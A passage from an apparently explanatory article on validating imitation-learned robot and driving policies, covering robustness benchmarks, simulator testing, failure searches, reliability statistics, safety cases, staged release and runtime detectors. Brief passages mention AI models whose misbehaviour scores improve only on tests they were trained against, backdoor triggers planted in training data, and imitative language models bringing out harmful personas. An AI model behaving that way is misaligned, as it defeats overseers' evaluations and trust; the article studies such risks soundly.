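*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests policies under 22 changes, including delayed commands and faulty position readings, each at three strengths. Every changed rollout has an unchanged counterpart with the same task and random seed. The seven policies tested succeeded in 79% to 97% of the unchanged rollouts and 40% to 63% of the changed ones. Their ranking also changed. AVA-VLA scored 95% and CogACT 94% in the unchanged rollouts, but under the changes AVA-VLA scored 50% and CogACT 58%.

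Testing at all three strengths shows whether a policy fails gradually or suddenly. With motion blur, π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success at the mildest setting, 36% at the middle one and 0.5% at the strongest. With distracting instructions, OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.5% at the mildest setting. For the jar arm, dimming the lights in steps would show how dark it can get before the policy fails, which a single test in dim light would not.

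### Changes the camera cannot see

A policy trained on demonstrations with empty jars may later have to lift a full one, which can look much the same but weigh several times more. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested five frozen policies under eleven hidden physical changes like this. In some, the simulated arm carried out only 30% or 50% of each commanded movement. Others added delays, weakened joints, or put an extra load on the arm while it held something. The average success rate was 27.8%, and no policy exceeded 35%. In a separate test, making objects 100 times heavier without changing their appearance reduced the success rate of one policy, Cosmos Policy, from 98.8% to 58.0%.

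These changes are deliberately severe, so the percentages don't predict what would happen with a full jar. But they are a good reason to test weight and wear separately from appearance. Zhang and colleagues also cite a two-armed benchmark in which changes to physics, table geometry and camera position together cut π0.5's success from 76.8% to 31.6%. Visual and layout changes alone lowered it by at most 6 points.

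RoboAda is an adapter that corrects a frozen policy's commands. After each chunk of actions, it compares the movement the arm made with the movement it should have made. If the arm went only half as far as commanded, the adapter enlarges the next commands. To avoid reacting to random noise, it compares three explanations for the difference: nothing has changed, all commands are scaled or shifted, or the change depends on the arm's state, such as whether it is holding something. The adapter raised average success under the eleven changes from 27.8% to 62.9%. When nothing had changed, success stayed within 4 points of the frozen policy's. The policy's parameters stay fixed, but the adapter keeps changing the commands, so a team using it would have to test the two together.

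### Pushing a driving policy off course

openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai, steers ordinary cars while a driver supervises. Its developers test whether the policy can recover from situations that good human drivers rarely get into. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, compare three ways of training it. Off-policy training is behaviour cloning on recorded human driving. The other two are on-policy, meaning that the policy drives in a simulator and learns from the situations it reaches:

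- The reprojective simulator takes a real camera image, estimates how far away everything in it is, and redraws the scene from where the policy has steered the car.
- The world model, trained on recorded drives, generates every new camera image itself.

In both simulators, a second model supplies the right action wherever the policy has strayed, as the operator does in DAgger. It can do this because it is given the human driver's position a few seconds later and plans a path back to that point. comma.ai's companion article, *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), explains that a model given only the past does not recover from its own mistakes.

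Goff and colleagues then tested the policies in MetaDrive, a separate driving simulator. The car started slightly out of position and had to either settle where a human would drive or complete a lane change.

| | Off-policy | Reprojective simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled in the lane | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed the lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
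| Average error on held-out recordings | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The policy with the lowest held-out error failed 19 of the 24 lane tests. The table covers too few scenarios to rank the two on-policy methods, but off-policy training was almost certainly worse.

The simulators' redrawn images contain smears and gaps, which get worse as the car moves away from the original camera position. The right action is to steer back, so a policy can learn to steer by the smears and ignore the lane lines, which would work in that simulator and fail on a real road. This is causal confusion with a cue that the simulator created, and a test in the same simulator probably wouldn't reveal it. Goff and colleagues reduced the risk by adding noise that limits the policy to roughly 700 bits of information from each image. Testing in MetaDrive was a further safeguard, because its images don't have the same smears.

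The release notes for *openpilot 0.11* (2026) describe comma.ai's first driving model trained entirely in the learned simulator. In one test, comma.ai pushes the simulated car a metre to the left or right and lets the model bring it back. The model got better at recovering as training went on. Another test starts the car at different speeds on an empty highway and checks whether it settles at a sensible one. Earlier models did this unreliably because the reprojective simulator could show only small changes in speed, and comma.ai reports a clear improvement. It also expects that a policy smaller than its simulator won't learn to exploit the simulator's flaws, but this is a hypothesis, so testing in an independent simulator would still be wise.

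A push inside a world model may also move the car less than intended. When Goff and colleagues commanded a half-metre drift in an earlier version, the generated images showed a somewhat smaller one. A tester should therefore measure how far the car appears to have moved in the images before concluding that the policy recovered.

comma.ai also introduces changes in stages. The driving model in *openpilot 0.9.9* (2025) was meant to drive much like its predecessor, and tested whether training on 5 images a second instead of 20 did any harm. The same release estimated each car's steering delay in shadow mode, which means that the software calculated the value without using it. After checking the data, comma.ai switched the estimate on in *openpilot 0.10* (2025). It also tested that release's detection of stopped cars in 25 simulated approaches. The fully simulator-trained model reached the nightly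 channel, which carries development versions of the software, on 19 January 2026, before the general release. Users there came to prefer its control of speed to the older cruise control.

Real drivers encounter conditions that no tester thought to simulate, but their preferences are weak evidence of safety. In the earlier field comparison, 500 users made about 47,000 trips with the reprojective policy and 40,000 with the world-model policy. They had the system switched on for 48% of the distance with the reprojective policy and 52% with the world-model policy. These figures show that people found both policies useful, but not how often either would have crashed without a driver ready to take over. The equivalent for the jar arm would be a trial period in which someone stays at the stop button and the team counts every stop.

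### Searching for failures

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures. A more efficient search covers many conditions, concentrates on those that look worst, and tests them on the robot. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) does most of this search without the robot. It uses an image generator to change the lighting, background or surrounding objects in images from normal operation. A detector built for the particular policy measures how abnormal the edited images are, and the method uses this to predict the success rate. In tests on real robots under twelve conditions, the predictions were off by a little under 19 percentage points on average. That is too inaccurate for a release decision but useful for deciding what to test first. Because the method edits only images, it cannot detect physical problems, such as a full jar being too heavy.

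A video world model can extend the search by generating what happens after each action. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) used one to look for unsafe behaviour as well as lower success. World models can hallucinate, so a team that finds a failure in one has to reproduce it on the real arm, with a padded dummy in place of a person.

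Even a reproduced failure has no probability until the team knows how often its conditions occur. The overall failure rate is

q = Σ P(c) × P(failure | c)

where the sum runs over all conditions c. A search estimates the second factor for a few conditions and says nothing about the first. Suppose it finds that the arm fails to stop for a grey sleeve in dim light in 8 of 10 trials. If that situation occurs once in 200,000 rollouts, it causes about 4 blows per million, which is four times the limit. If it occurs once in 20 million, it causes 0.04. Because other failures can only add to the total, a search can show that the arm breaks the limit but not that it meets it.

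Benchmark averages also don't estimate success in any actual workplace. A 60% average on LIBERO-MOR, for example, gives equal weight to each of 22 changes, regardless of how often each occurs in practice, and ten of those changes affect the camera image.

When a condition's frequency is known, staged tests can save many rollouts. If a colleague reaches across the bench once in 2,000 rollouts, then 1,500 staged reaches are as many as would occur in three million ordinary rollouts. If none ends in contact, the confidence bound for zero failures puts the rate of such contact at no more than one per million rollouts. The staged reaches have to resemble real ones, though, or the team has to reweight the results. Suppose 10 of 500 reaches in dim light end in contact, and none of 500 in bright light. The raw rate is 1%, but if only 5% of real reaches happen in dim light, the weighted rate is 0.1%.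 The bound also depends on the estimate of one reach in 2,000 rollouts, and it doesn't cover other ways the arm could hit someone.

### When a team trains on its probes

Once a probe has exposed a failure, the obvious repair is to add similar cases to the training data. Fei and colleagues did this with more than 20,000 demonstrations in varied scenes, and success with changed camera viewpoints rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. This gain is useful if cameras move in deployment, but because the demonstrations now include changed viewpoints, the new score is weak evidence of how the policy handles changes left out of training. Success from unfamiliar starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

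Language models can show the same pattern. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) describes experiments at the AI company Anthropic on its older Claude models. Training a model on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Other training carried over to very different situations. For example, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas.

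Dividing the probes before anyone sees the results is a sensible precaution. The jar arm's team could use one set to find and repair weaknesses, and keep another, with different objects, cues and physical changes, for the final checkpoint. If the checkpoint fails the second set and the team trains on those failures, the next attempt needs new probes. Even then, every probe can miss a hidden trigger, such as an unusual phrase or pattern that someone has planted in the training data to set off a harmful action.

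## The case that the policy is safe enough to release

Probes can show that the arm is too dangerous to release, but showing that it is safe enough is much harder when the harm is rare. Suppose a customer wants ten jar arms in one building, each doing 1,000 rollouts a day. At the limit used so far, one blow per million rollouts, the ten arms together could strike somebody every 100 days, so the customer asks for a limit of one per 10 million. By the 3/n rule, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 30 million rollouts without a blow, or 82 years for one arm. An arm that exactly met the limit would pass this test only 5% of the time, and even an arm ten times safer would pass only 74% of the time.

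### Why testing alone falls short

Engineers met this problem long before learned policies. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered uses such as passenger aircraft, where a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from a test without failures. If the failure rate is constant and the test has lasted for a time t₀, the probability of a further time t without failure is

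t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives 50%. So if the record is the team's only evidence, an arm that has run for a year without hitting anyone has an even chance of doing so for another year. To be 95% sure of one harmless year, the team would first need 19 harmless years.

An observer who is confident before a test can be confident after it, but mostly because of that initial belief. In one example, the observer wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours, but is prepared to test for only 1,000. To reach that conclusion, the observer has to believe it almost fully before the test begins.

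Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less. In a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up first, so later fixes remove rarer ones. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and so can retraining a policy.

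*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars must drive to show how their safety compares with that of human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing that self-driving cars do no worse takes 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing that they are 20% safer takes about 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. If they are only 5% safer, showing it takes 215 billion miles. Less severe harm takes fewer miles to test for because it is more common. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than human drivers'.

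The limit these results set depends on the system and on what evidence its makers can collect. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, but then the main doubt is whether the test set-up itself is right.

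Waiting for certainty also puts people at risk. The machine now in use strikes two people per million rollouts, so it would strike about 60 over the 30 million rollouts that the test requires. If the new arm is much safer, releasing it now would prevent most of those strikes.

### The argument from a safe demonstrator

Imitation seems to offer a shortcut, because the policy copies someone whom people already trust. Laid out in full, the argument is:

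1. The demonstrator is safe.
2. The policy behaves much as the demonstrator does.
3. It also does so in the situations it will meet in use.
4. Therefore the policy is safe.

The first premise is false for the jar arm. Its operator strikes somebody four times per million rollouts, which is 40 times the new limit, so a perfect copy of the operator would also exceed the limit. In practice, the team may not know the operator's rate, since measuring it takes as many rollouts as measuring the arm's.

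For the second premise, the bound 1 − exp(−D) offers support in principle, but nobody can measure D for a human demonstrator.

The third premise has the least support. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that if all we know about a model is that it was trained on prediction, it could behave arbitrarily off-distribution. They conclude that developers need some account of what the model is predicting before they can use it safely. Probes provide evidence, but only about situations that somebody thought to test.

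Even if all three premises held, the conclusion might not follow, because the premises concern single rollouts and harm accumulates across many. An operator who moves 100 jars a day strikes somebody about once in 2,500 days. A perfect copy that moves 1,000 a day does so about every 250 days, and ten such copies do so about every 25. The copies also have the same blind spots, which ten operators would not, so if the policy misses a grey sleeve, all ten arms will miss it.

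Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, object more broadly to the idea that imitation keeps an AI system at a human level. Developers train a language model on almost all available text, so it learns to imitate many people. It can draw on more knowledge than any one person has, use tools, search much faster, and run as many copies that exchange information quickly. Some of the people it imitates lie or mean harm, and a prompt can bring out the behaviour of one of them. So no single person's abilities or record of good conduct limits what such a system can do.

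Copying several people can also cause trouble in a robot arm. Suppose one operator always carries jars past a colleague on the left and another goes right. A policy trained to minimise squared error may average the two routes and run straight into the colleague, even though both demonstrators were safe. Its error on each held-out demonstration is only half the distance between the two safe routes. A policy that outputs probabilities can keep the routes separate.

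### How much of the argument survives

The best reply gives up the claim that a copy can't outdo the original. It keeps a narrower claim, that whatever the demonstrator almost never causes will stay rare. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for their imitator, which keeps asking the demonstrator for help. (Michael Cohen is an author of both this paper and the one by Bengio and colleagues.)

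One of their theorems bounds the KL divergence in the opposite direction from D, which can be very different from D. Suppose a policy copies the operator in 99% of rollouts and in the other 1% does something the operator never does. D is only 0.01 nats, because it averages over the operator's rollouts, and the policy still gives each of those 99% of its original probability. The reverse divergence is infinite, because it averages over the policy's own rollouts. Any finite bound on the reverse divergence therefore rules out actions the operator would never take. The theorem's bound grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average per decision shrinks towards zero.

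This reply suits narrow systems best because it compares the imitator with the demonstrator doing the whole job, and we can imagine an operator moving 1,000 jars a day. It's much harder to say what one person would have done in place of thousands of copies of a language model working at machine speed. Hubinger and colleagues suggest another way to defend the argument for language models, by conditioning the model to predict people we have reason to trust. They regard this as the safest known way to get human-level work out of such models, but also describe several ways it could go badly wrong.

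The proof by Cohen and colleagues no longer applies to a frozen policy, because the policy can't ask for help. Without the proof, we have only an expectation, supported by tests, that the jar arm's rate of blows will be somewhere near the operator's. Something other than imitation has to reduce the rate by the remaining factor of 40.

### Limits outside the policy

Bengio and colleagues list several ways to make a capable system less dangerous, including narrowing what it knows, restricting what it can do, and having a separate system check its actions. For a robot arm, the obvious restriction is a cap on speed and force in the low-level controller, which applies whatever the policy commands. At a low enough speed, contact is only a nudge. The arm could also have a scanner that stops it when somebody comes within reach. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical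 Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this kind of arrangement as a doer, a checker and a fallback. On the jar arm, the policy is the doer, the scanner is the checker and a controlled stop is the fallback.

Let q be the probability that, during a rollout, the policy starts a movement that would hit somebody, and let f be the probability that the limiter fails to prevent the blow. If the two failures are independent, the rate of blows per rollout is qf. The team could then keep that rate to at most 1 in 10 million by showing that q is at most 1 in 10,000 and f is at most 1 in 1,000.

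To be 95% confident in the product, the team can require 97.5% confidence in each part, which changes the 3 in the 3/n rule to 3.69. It needs:

- 36,900 rollouts in which the policy never starts a dangerous movement, which take 37 days. A policy that would hit three people per million rollouts passes this test about 90% of the time.
- 3,690 staged tests in which a padded dummy enters the arm's path and the limiter always works. At one a minute for eight hours a day, these take another eight days.

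An independent limiter therefore cuts the burden from 82 years to about 45 days.

Dependence can undo most of this. In general, q and f vary with the situation x, and the rate of blows is the average of their product:

average of q(x)f(x) = (average q) × (average f) + covariance of q and f

Suppose that in 1% of rollouts a colleague in dark sleeves is working nearby in dim light. The scanner misses dark sleeves one time in ten and never misses anything else, so its average failure rate is 1 in 1,000, as required. But the policy's camera also picks up dark sleeves poorly, and half of the policy's dangerous movements happen in that 1% of rollouts. The limiter therefore fails during 5% of dangerous movements. With q at 1 in 10,000, the arms strike somebody five times per million rollouts, which is 50 times the limit, even though both averages are the same as in the first calculation.

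Littlewood and Strigini expected this pattern even in systems that separate teams built. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the other is more likely to fail too. In the experiments they cite, adding a second version of a program improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions failed independently.

The team can reduce the problem by testing the limiter in the situations where the policy goes wrong, which estimates the 5% directly. It can also choose a limiter that fails for different reasons than the policy does. A fixed speed cap, for example, doesn't need to detect a sleeve, though it could still be set wrong or share a fault with the rest of the arm.

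Narrowing the operating conditions reduces the number of dangerous situations. If a gate keeps people out of the arm's reach in all but one rollout in 20, the arm can hit someone only in that one. This requires a switch that stops the arm whenever the gate opens, and a sign on the gate should count for much less in the safety case.

A supervisor with a stop button is unlikely to interrupt a swing that takes half a second, but can prevent another one and can notice problems that develop gradually, such as an arm that passes a little closer to the walkway with each delivery.

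### Combining harmless use with earlier evidence

The team may have good reasons to trust the arm before it has done many rollouts, but it is hard to take those reasons into account without being too optimistic. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) address this problem with conservative Bayesian inference in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people can justify one, and when failures are rare, its details can determine the conclusion. The conservative method requires only a partial belief, such as "we are 90% confident that the rate of blows is at most ε". It then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the lowest final confidence.

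For a test without failures, the worst prior has a simple form. It puts the favourable probability, θ, exactly at ε, and puts the rest just above the limit p, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n harmless rollouts, confidence that the rate is within the limit is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With p at one in 10 million and ε at one in 100 million, reaching 95% confidence takes:

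| Confidence before testing (θ) | Harmless rollouts needed | Years at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million | 90 |
| 80% | 17 million | 47 |
| 90% | 8.3 million | 23 |
| 94% | 2.1 million | 6 |

A team that starts at 50% confidence needs slightly more rollouts than the 3/n rule requires, while a team that starts at 94% needs very few. Most of the final confidence then comes from the prior, as in Littlewood and Strigini's example, so the case depends on whether the prior is justified.

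Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the case on simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, because engineers can verify those by conventional methods. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) similarly says that simple protection software might be free of faults, but that nobody can expect this of learned software that drives a car.

A track record can also support the case for release. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all n previous projects, an observer with no other information should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding in the next. Eight earlier arms with the same limiter would justify a 90% probability of success for a new arm, provided that the new arm resembles them and somebody followed all eight long enough to know that they succeeded.

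The method is therefore more useful for the limiter than for the whole arm. If the team is already 90% confident that the limiter fails at most once in 10,000 demands, about 830 staged tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that it meets the required limit of one failure in 1,000 demands. The 3/n rule would require about 3,000 tests.

The general version of the method can also account for a blow, but it then needs a lowest credible failure rate above zero, since even a perfect policy can't prevent a bolt from shearing. Without that minimum, the worst prior could put all the favourable probability at a rate of zero, and a single blow would eliminate all confidence. Zhao and colleagues also advise against basing safety claims on a falling trend in takeovers by human drivers, which is more useful for planning.

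### Writing the case down

A safety case is a structured document that sets out a claim about safety, the evidence for it, and the argument connecting the two. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published by the American safety organisation UL in 2020, requires one. Developers choose and defend their own measures, since the standard doesn't prescribe a number of test miles or a maximum failure rate. They also have someone independent assess the case, and they keep checking its assumptions once the product is in use.

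The jar arm's main claim would be that the arms strike people at most once per 10 million rollouts in their stated operating conditions. It would rest on smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy starts a dangerous movement in at most 1 in 10,000 rollouts | 36,900 rollouts without one | Hardly anyone came near the arm during the test |
| The limiter fails at most once in 1,000 demands | 3,690 staged tests without a failure | The tests left out dark sleeves |
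| The two don't tend to fail together | Staged tests in situations where the policy went wrong | A setting or sensor that both depend on |
| The arm runs only in its operating conditions | Gate switch, light sensor and a log of every stop | Staff tape down the gate switch |

The argument multiplies the first two rates to get one in 10 million. Multiplying them requires the third claim, and applying the test results to daily work requires the fourth. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes conservative Bayesian inference as one way to support a claim about a failure rate, and notes that high prior confidence could reduce the required testing to a feasible amount.

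The right-hand column is the most valuable part of the table because people who write a safety case usually want the product released, and they can easily collect evidence for a claim without looking for ways it could be false. The third claim is the most likely to be wrong, because it is the hardest to test and the calculation depends heavily on it.

### What a long record of use can add

Waymo's driverless cars show how strong evidence from use can eventually become. The company's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and compares this with its own count. In round numbers:

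| Crashes involving | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |

Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20% reduction in injuries would take 161 million miles. Waymo's reductions are much larger, so they took far fewer miles to show. The company published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), and the current figures use the same methods.

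The reduction in the second row depends partly on an adjustment for unreported crashes by human drivers. Waymo estimates that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The airbag figures don't use this adjustment.

Waymo says that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance. The comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, and the cities involved have little snow.

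The figures are also hard to apply to a decision about freezing an imitation policy. They pool many versions of the software, so they describe a development programme rather than one fixed policy. And the Waymo Driver isn't purely imitative. It is a large system with many safeguards and can request information from remote staff in unusual situations. Its record is excellent evidence that such a system can be much safer than average human drivers on city streets, but weak evidence about what imitation achieves by itself.

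This record also didn't justify the original release, since most of it didn't exist yet. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether to release each version, and later uses the crash figures to check whether that process works.

### A staged release

Aircraft are also approved before most of the evidence about their safety exists. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that flight tests before certification might amount to about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 family had already made more than 62 million. No test programme could cover an aircraft type's whole life, but regulators need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. If those months go well, they provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

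Conservative Bayesian inference can express this too. Suppose the team is 90% confident that the jar arms strike people at most once per 100 million rollouts. The probability that ten arms get through their first three months without striking anyone is then at least 89%, and for ten years it is at least 62%, so the same belief supports a short release much better than a long one. Bishop and colleagues call the step-by-step version of this argument "confidence bootstrapping".

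For the jar arm, the stages could be:

| Stage | Exposure | Total rollouts by the end | Bound from use alone, if there are no blows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One arm, with a supervisor, for 37 days | 37,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 2 | Ten arms in one building for 90 days | 937,000 | 1 in 310,000 |
| 3 | The same ten arms for a year | 4.6 million | 1 in 1.5 million |
| 4 | 100 arms at ten sites for 255 days | 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

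The stopping rules are:

- In stage 1, stop if the policy starts any dangerous movement, even if the limiter catches it.
- From stage 2 onwards, stop every arm after any blow, wherever it happens.
- Also stop if the limiter has to prevent a blow in more than 1 in 10,000 rollouts in any week. For ten arms, that means more than seven times.

The last column always falls short of what the next stage requires. After stage 1, the record alone would be consistent with about 73 blows during stage 2, so the team also needs the limiter, the staged tests and the prior evidence to justify moving on. The record from use gradually provides more of the support, and by the end of stage 4 it is enough on its own to support the limit.

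Releasing the policy in stages also reduces the harm if the safety case is wrong. Suppose the policy and the scanner share a weakness for dark sleeves, and the arms actually hit someone five times per million rollouts. A hundred arms would hit someone every two days, so several people could be hurt before the first report reached anyone able to stop the fleet. Ten arms would hit someone about every 20 days. If 1 rollout in 10,000 included a dangerous movement, stage 1 would have a 97.5% chance of revealing the problem, most likely through a movement that the limiter caught.

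Stage 4 adds new buildings, and the earlier rollouts count in full only if the new buildings are no more dangerous than the first. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) treats this assumption as a separate belief with its own probability, which the team has to defend like any other part of the case. Opening the ten sites one at a time would be sensible.

If an arm strikes somebody, the team has to find out why before any arm runs again. If the team decides the system is still sound and continues with it unchanged, the same bound would take about 47 million rollouts instead of 30 million, and the original plan must have allowed for this. If the team retrains the policy, the new policy starts at stage 1.

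## What to freeze, and when the evidence stops applying

A staged release pools results from months of rollouts, and the pooled results are useful only if the same system produced them all. Freezing the network's weights doesn't ensure this, because the same weights can behave very differently when other settings change.

### More than the weights

Kang (2026), in *The Latent That Never Was*, retested whether ACT, a type of policy that predicts chunks of actions, benefits from an encoder that runs only during training. The original ACT paper reported that removing the encoder cut average success on two simulated tasks from 35% to 2%, but Kang could not reproduce the drop. On one task, passing a cube between two grippers, policies with the encoder were 4.4 percentage points ahead at their final checkpoints. When Kang instead used the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each of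 the same runs, they were 4.1 points behind. Both gaps are well within the variation between training runs, so neither shows whether the encoder helps.

How the robot carried out the actions made a larger difference. ACT can carry out each chunk in full, or it can predict a new one at every step and average the overlapping predictions. Kang compared the two modes using the same checkpoints and 128 starting positions. Averaging raised success by 15.6 points for policies without the encoder and lowered it by 3.6 points for policies with it. If a team changes the mode after testing, its test results no longer apply to the system it deploys.

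For the jar arm, the team should freeze:

- the checkpoint, including whether it is an averaged copy of the weights
- image cropping, resizing and compression, and the numbers that scale inputs and outputs
- sampling settings, such as the number of refinement steps in a diffusion policy (for a language model, the temperature and standing instructions)
- the control rate and the low-level controller's gains
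- how many predicted actions the arm executes before replanning, and whether it averages overlapping predictions
- the limiter's settings and software, and what the arm does after the limiter stops it
- anything the system remembers from one rollout to the next

The scaling numbers are easy to overlook. Many policies output a standardised action, which software converts to a real one by multiplying by a scale and adding a mean. With a scale of 10 cm, an output of 0.5 becomes the mean plus 5 cm. If someone recalculates the scale from newer recordings and gets 12 cm, the same output becomes the mean plus 6 cm, and the extra centimetre could make the gripper miss the jar. Similarly, if the policy outputs a distance to move at each step, halving the control rate halves the arm's speed.

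Memory can change a system even more. Robo-COP, the self-retraining system in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, has a language model that directs the robot and keeps written notes on what has worked. One baseline kept notes but never updated the policy's weights. On a block-sorting task, it succeeded in 61% of 100 deployment rollouts, then in 6% of 50 test rollouts that started with the notes saved at the end of deployment. The test used new starting positions, which may explain part of the drop, but success had already declined late in deployment.

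Some systems have to adapt in use, as openpilot does when it estimates a car's steering delay. For these systems, the team should freeze the rule for adapting and the range of values it can produce, and test the policy at both ends of that range.

### Which evidence survives a change

Some changes affect how often a situation arises but not how the arm behaves in it. Suppose new colleagues reach across the bench in one rollout in 400, compared with one in 2,000 for the old ones. If they reach in much the same way, the 1,500 staged reaches without contact still support an upper bound of 0.2% on the chance of contact per reach. The team only has to redo the multiplication, which raises the overall bound from one contact per million rollouts to five.

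A new camera can change the failure rate in every situation, so the team can't correct for it by reweighting old results. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, raised a simulated camera by 10 cm partway through each rollout. The success rate fell from 98% to 84% for moving a can and from 77% to 53% for assembling a frame. On a real robot, a policy trained to wipe up spills with white and grey towels succeeded 82% of the time in familiar conditions and 52% with a green towel.

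For the jar arm, the main cases are:

| Change | What the team has to repeat | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| New or moved camera | Rollouts, probes and joint tests with the limiter | Tests of the limiter alone, if it has its own sensor |
| Light outside the tested range | Rollouts and probes, plus scanner tests if light affects the scanner | Tests of the fixed speed cap |
| New colleagues | The estimate of how often people reach in, plus staged reaches if they dress or move differently | Most evidence about dropped jars |
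| Retrained weights or new execution settings | All rollouts, probes and joint tests with the limiter | Tests of the limiter alone |
| New limiter software | All tests of the limiter | Most evidence about the policy's own movements |

### Alarms during a rollout

If nobody notices a change, the team won't know to repeat its tests. Runtime failure detectors can help by scoring each moment of a rollout and raising an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

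Xu and colleagues' FAIL-Detect needs only successful runs. Its most consistent score comes from a network that learns to turn familiar observations into ordinary random noise. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce unusually large noise, which raises the score. The threshold changes during the rollout because an observation that is normal at the start may be a bad sign later.

*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to distinguish successful rollouts from failed ones using the internal activity of a vision-language-action model. The network then scores rollouts on tasks that were not in its training data.

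Xu and colleagues set their thresholds for a false-alarm rate of 5%. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raise no alarm. Using the best score for each test, it averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. If the false-alarm rate really was 5%, the detector caught about 57% of failures in simulation. SAFE's comparable result is an area under the ROC curve of 78% on unseen tasks. Given one failed and one successful rollout, its detector scores the failed one higher 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

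Most alarms on a good policy would be false at these rates. The jar arm drops about 10 jars in its 1,000 daily rollouts. A detector that catches 57% of failures and has a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about six of the drops and 50 successful deliveries. Staff would probably start to ignore the alarms. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) proposes a second stage in which a vision-language model discards anomalies that don't threaten the task.

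Alarms can also come too late. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the score jumped as an object slipped out of the gripper. An alarm at that moment couldn't stop a glass jar from breaking. For the jar arm, a detector would be more useful for noticing changed conditions, and the limiter would still be needed to prevent blows.

### Why a threshold does not carry over to a new policy

Both detectors set their thresholds by conformal prediction. In a simplified version, the jar arm's team collects 99 successful rollouts, records the highest score in each, and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest of these scores. If the next successful rollout comes from the same distribution, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It raises an alarm only if it lands in the top five, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

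This argument puts no limit on missed failures. A 5% guarantee also requires at least 19 successes, but several of Xu and colleagues' real-robot tests used only 12 to 18 to set the threshold's width.

Retraining changes the distribution of the policy's rollouts. If the new policy takes a different route to the shelf, its successful deliveries might all score above the old threshold and be flagged as failures. Xu and colleagues saw a similar problem on real robots when they changed the conditions but kept the old thresholds. Most detectors did worse, and some flagged nearly every successful rollout. Thresholds based on successes from the new conditions worked better.

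*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows that reusing a guarantee can also be dangerous. The controllers it studies rely on an approximate model of the system and are not imitation policies, but the problem is the same. In the paper's example, the controller must keep a position x from falling below zero. The model assumes that a command u changes x at rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so near zero x moves in the opposite direction from the one the model predicts.

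The first policy always gives a negative command, which makes x rise, and every run is safe. From these runs, conformal prediction gives a margin, r, that the model's error will probably not exceed. The team then builds r into a new controller. Near x = 0, the new controller gives a positive command of at least r. The command is meant to push x up, but it pushes x below zero, and the model's error there is at least 2r. The calculation of r was correct for the first policy, but the new controller gives commands that the first policy never gave.

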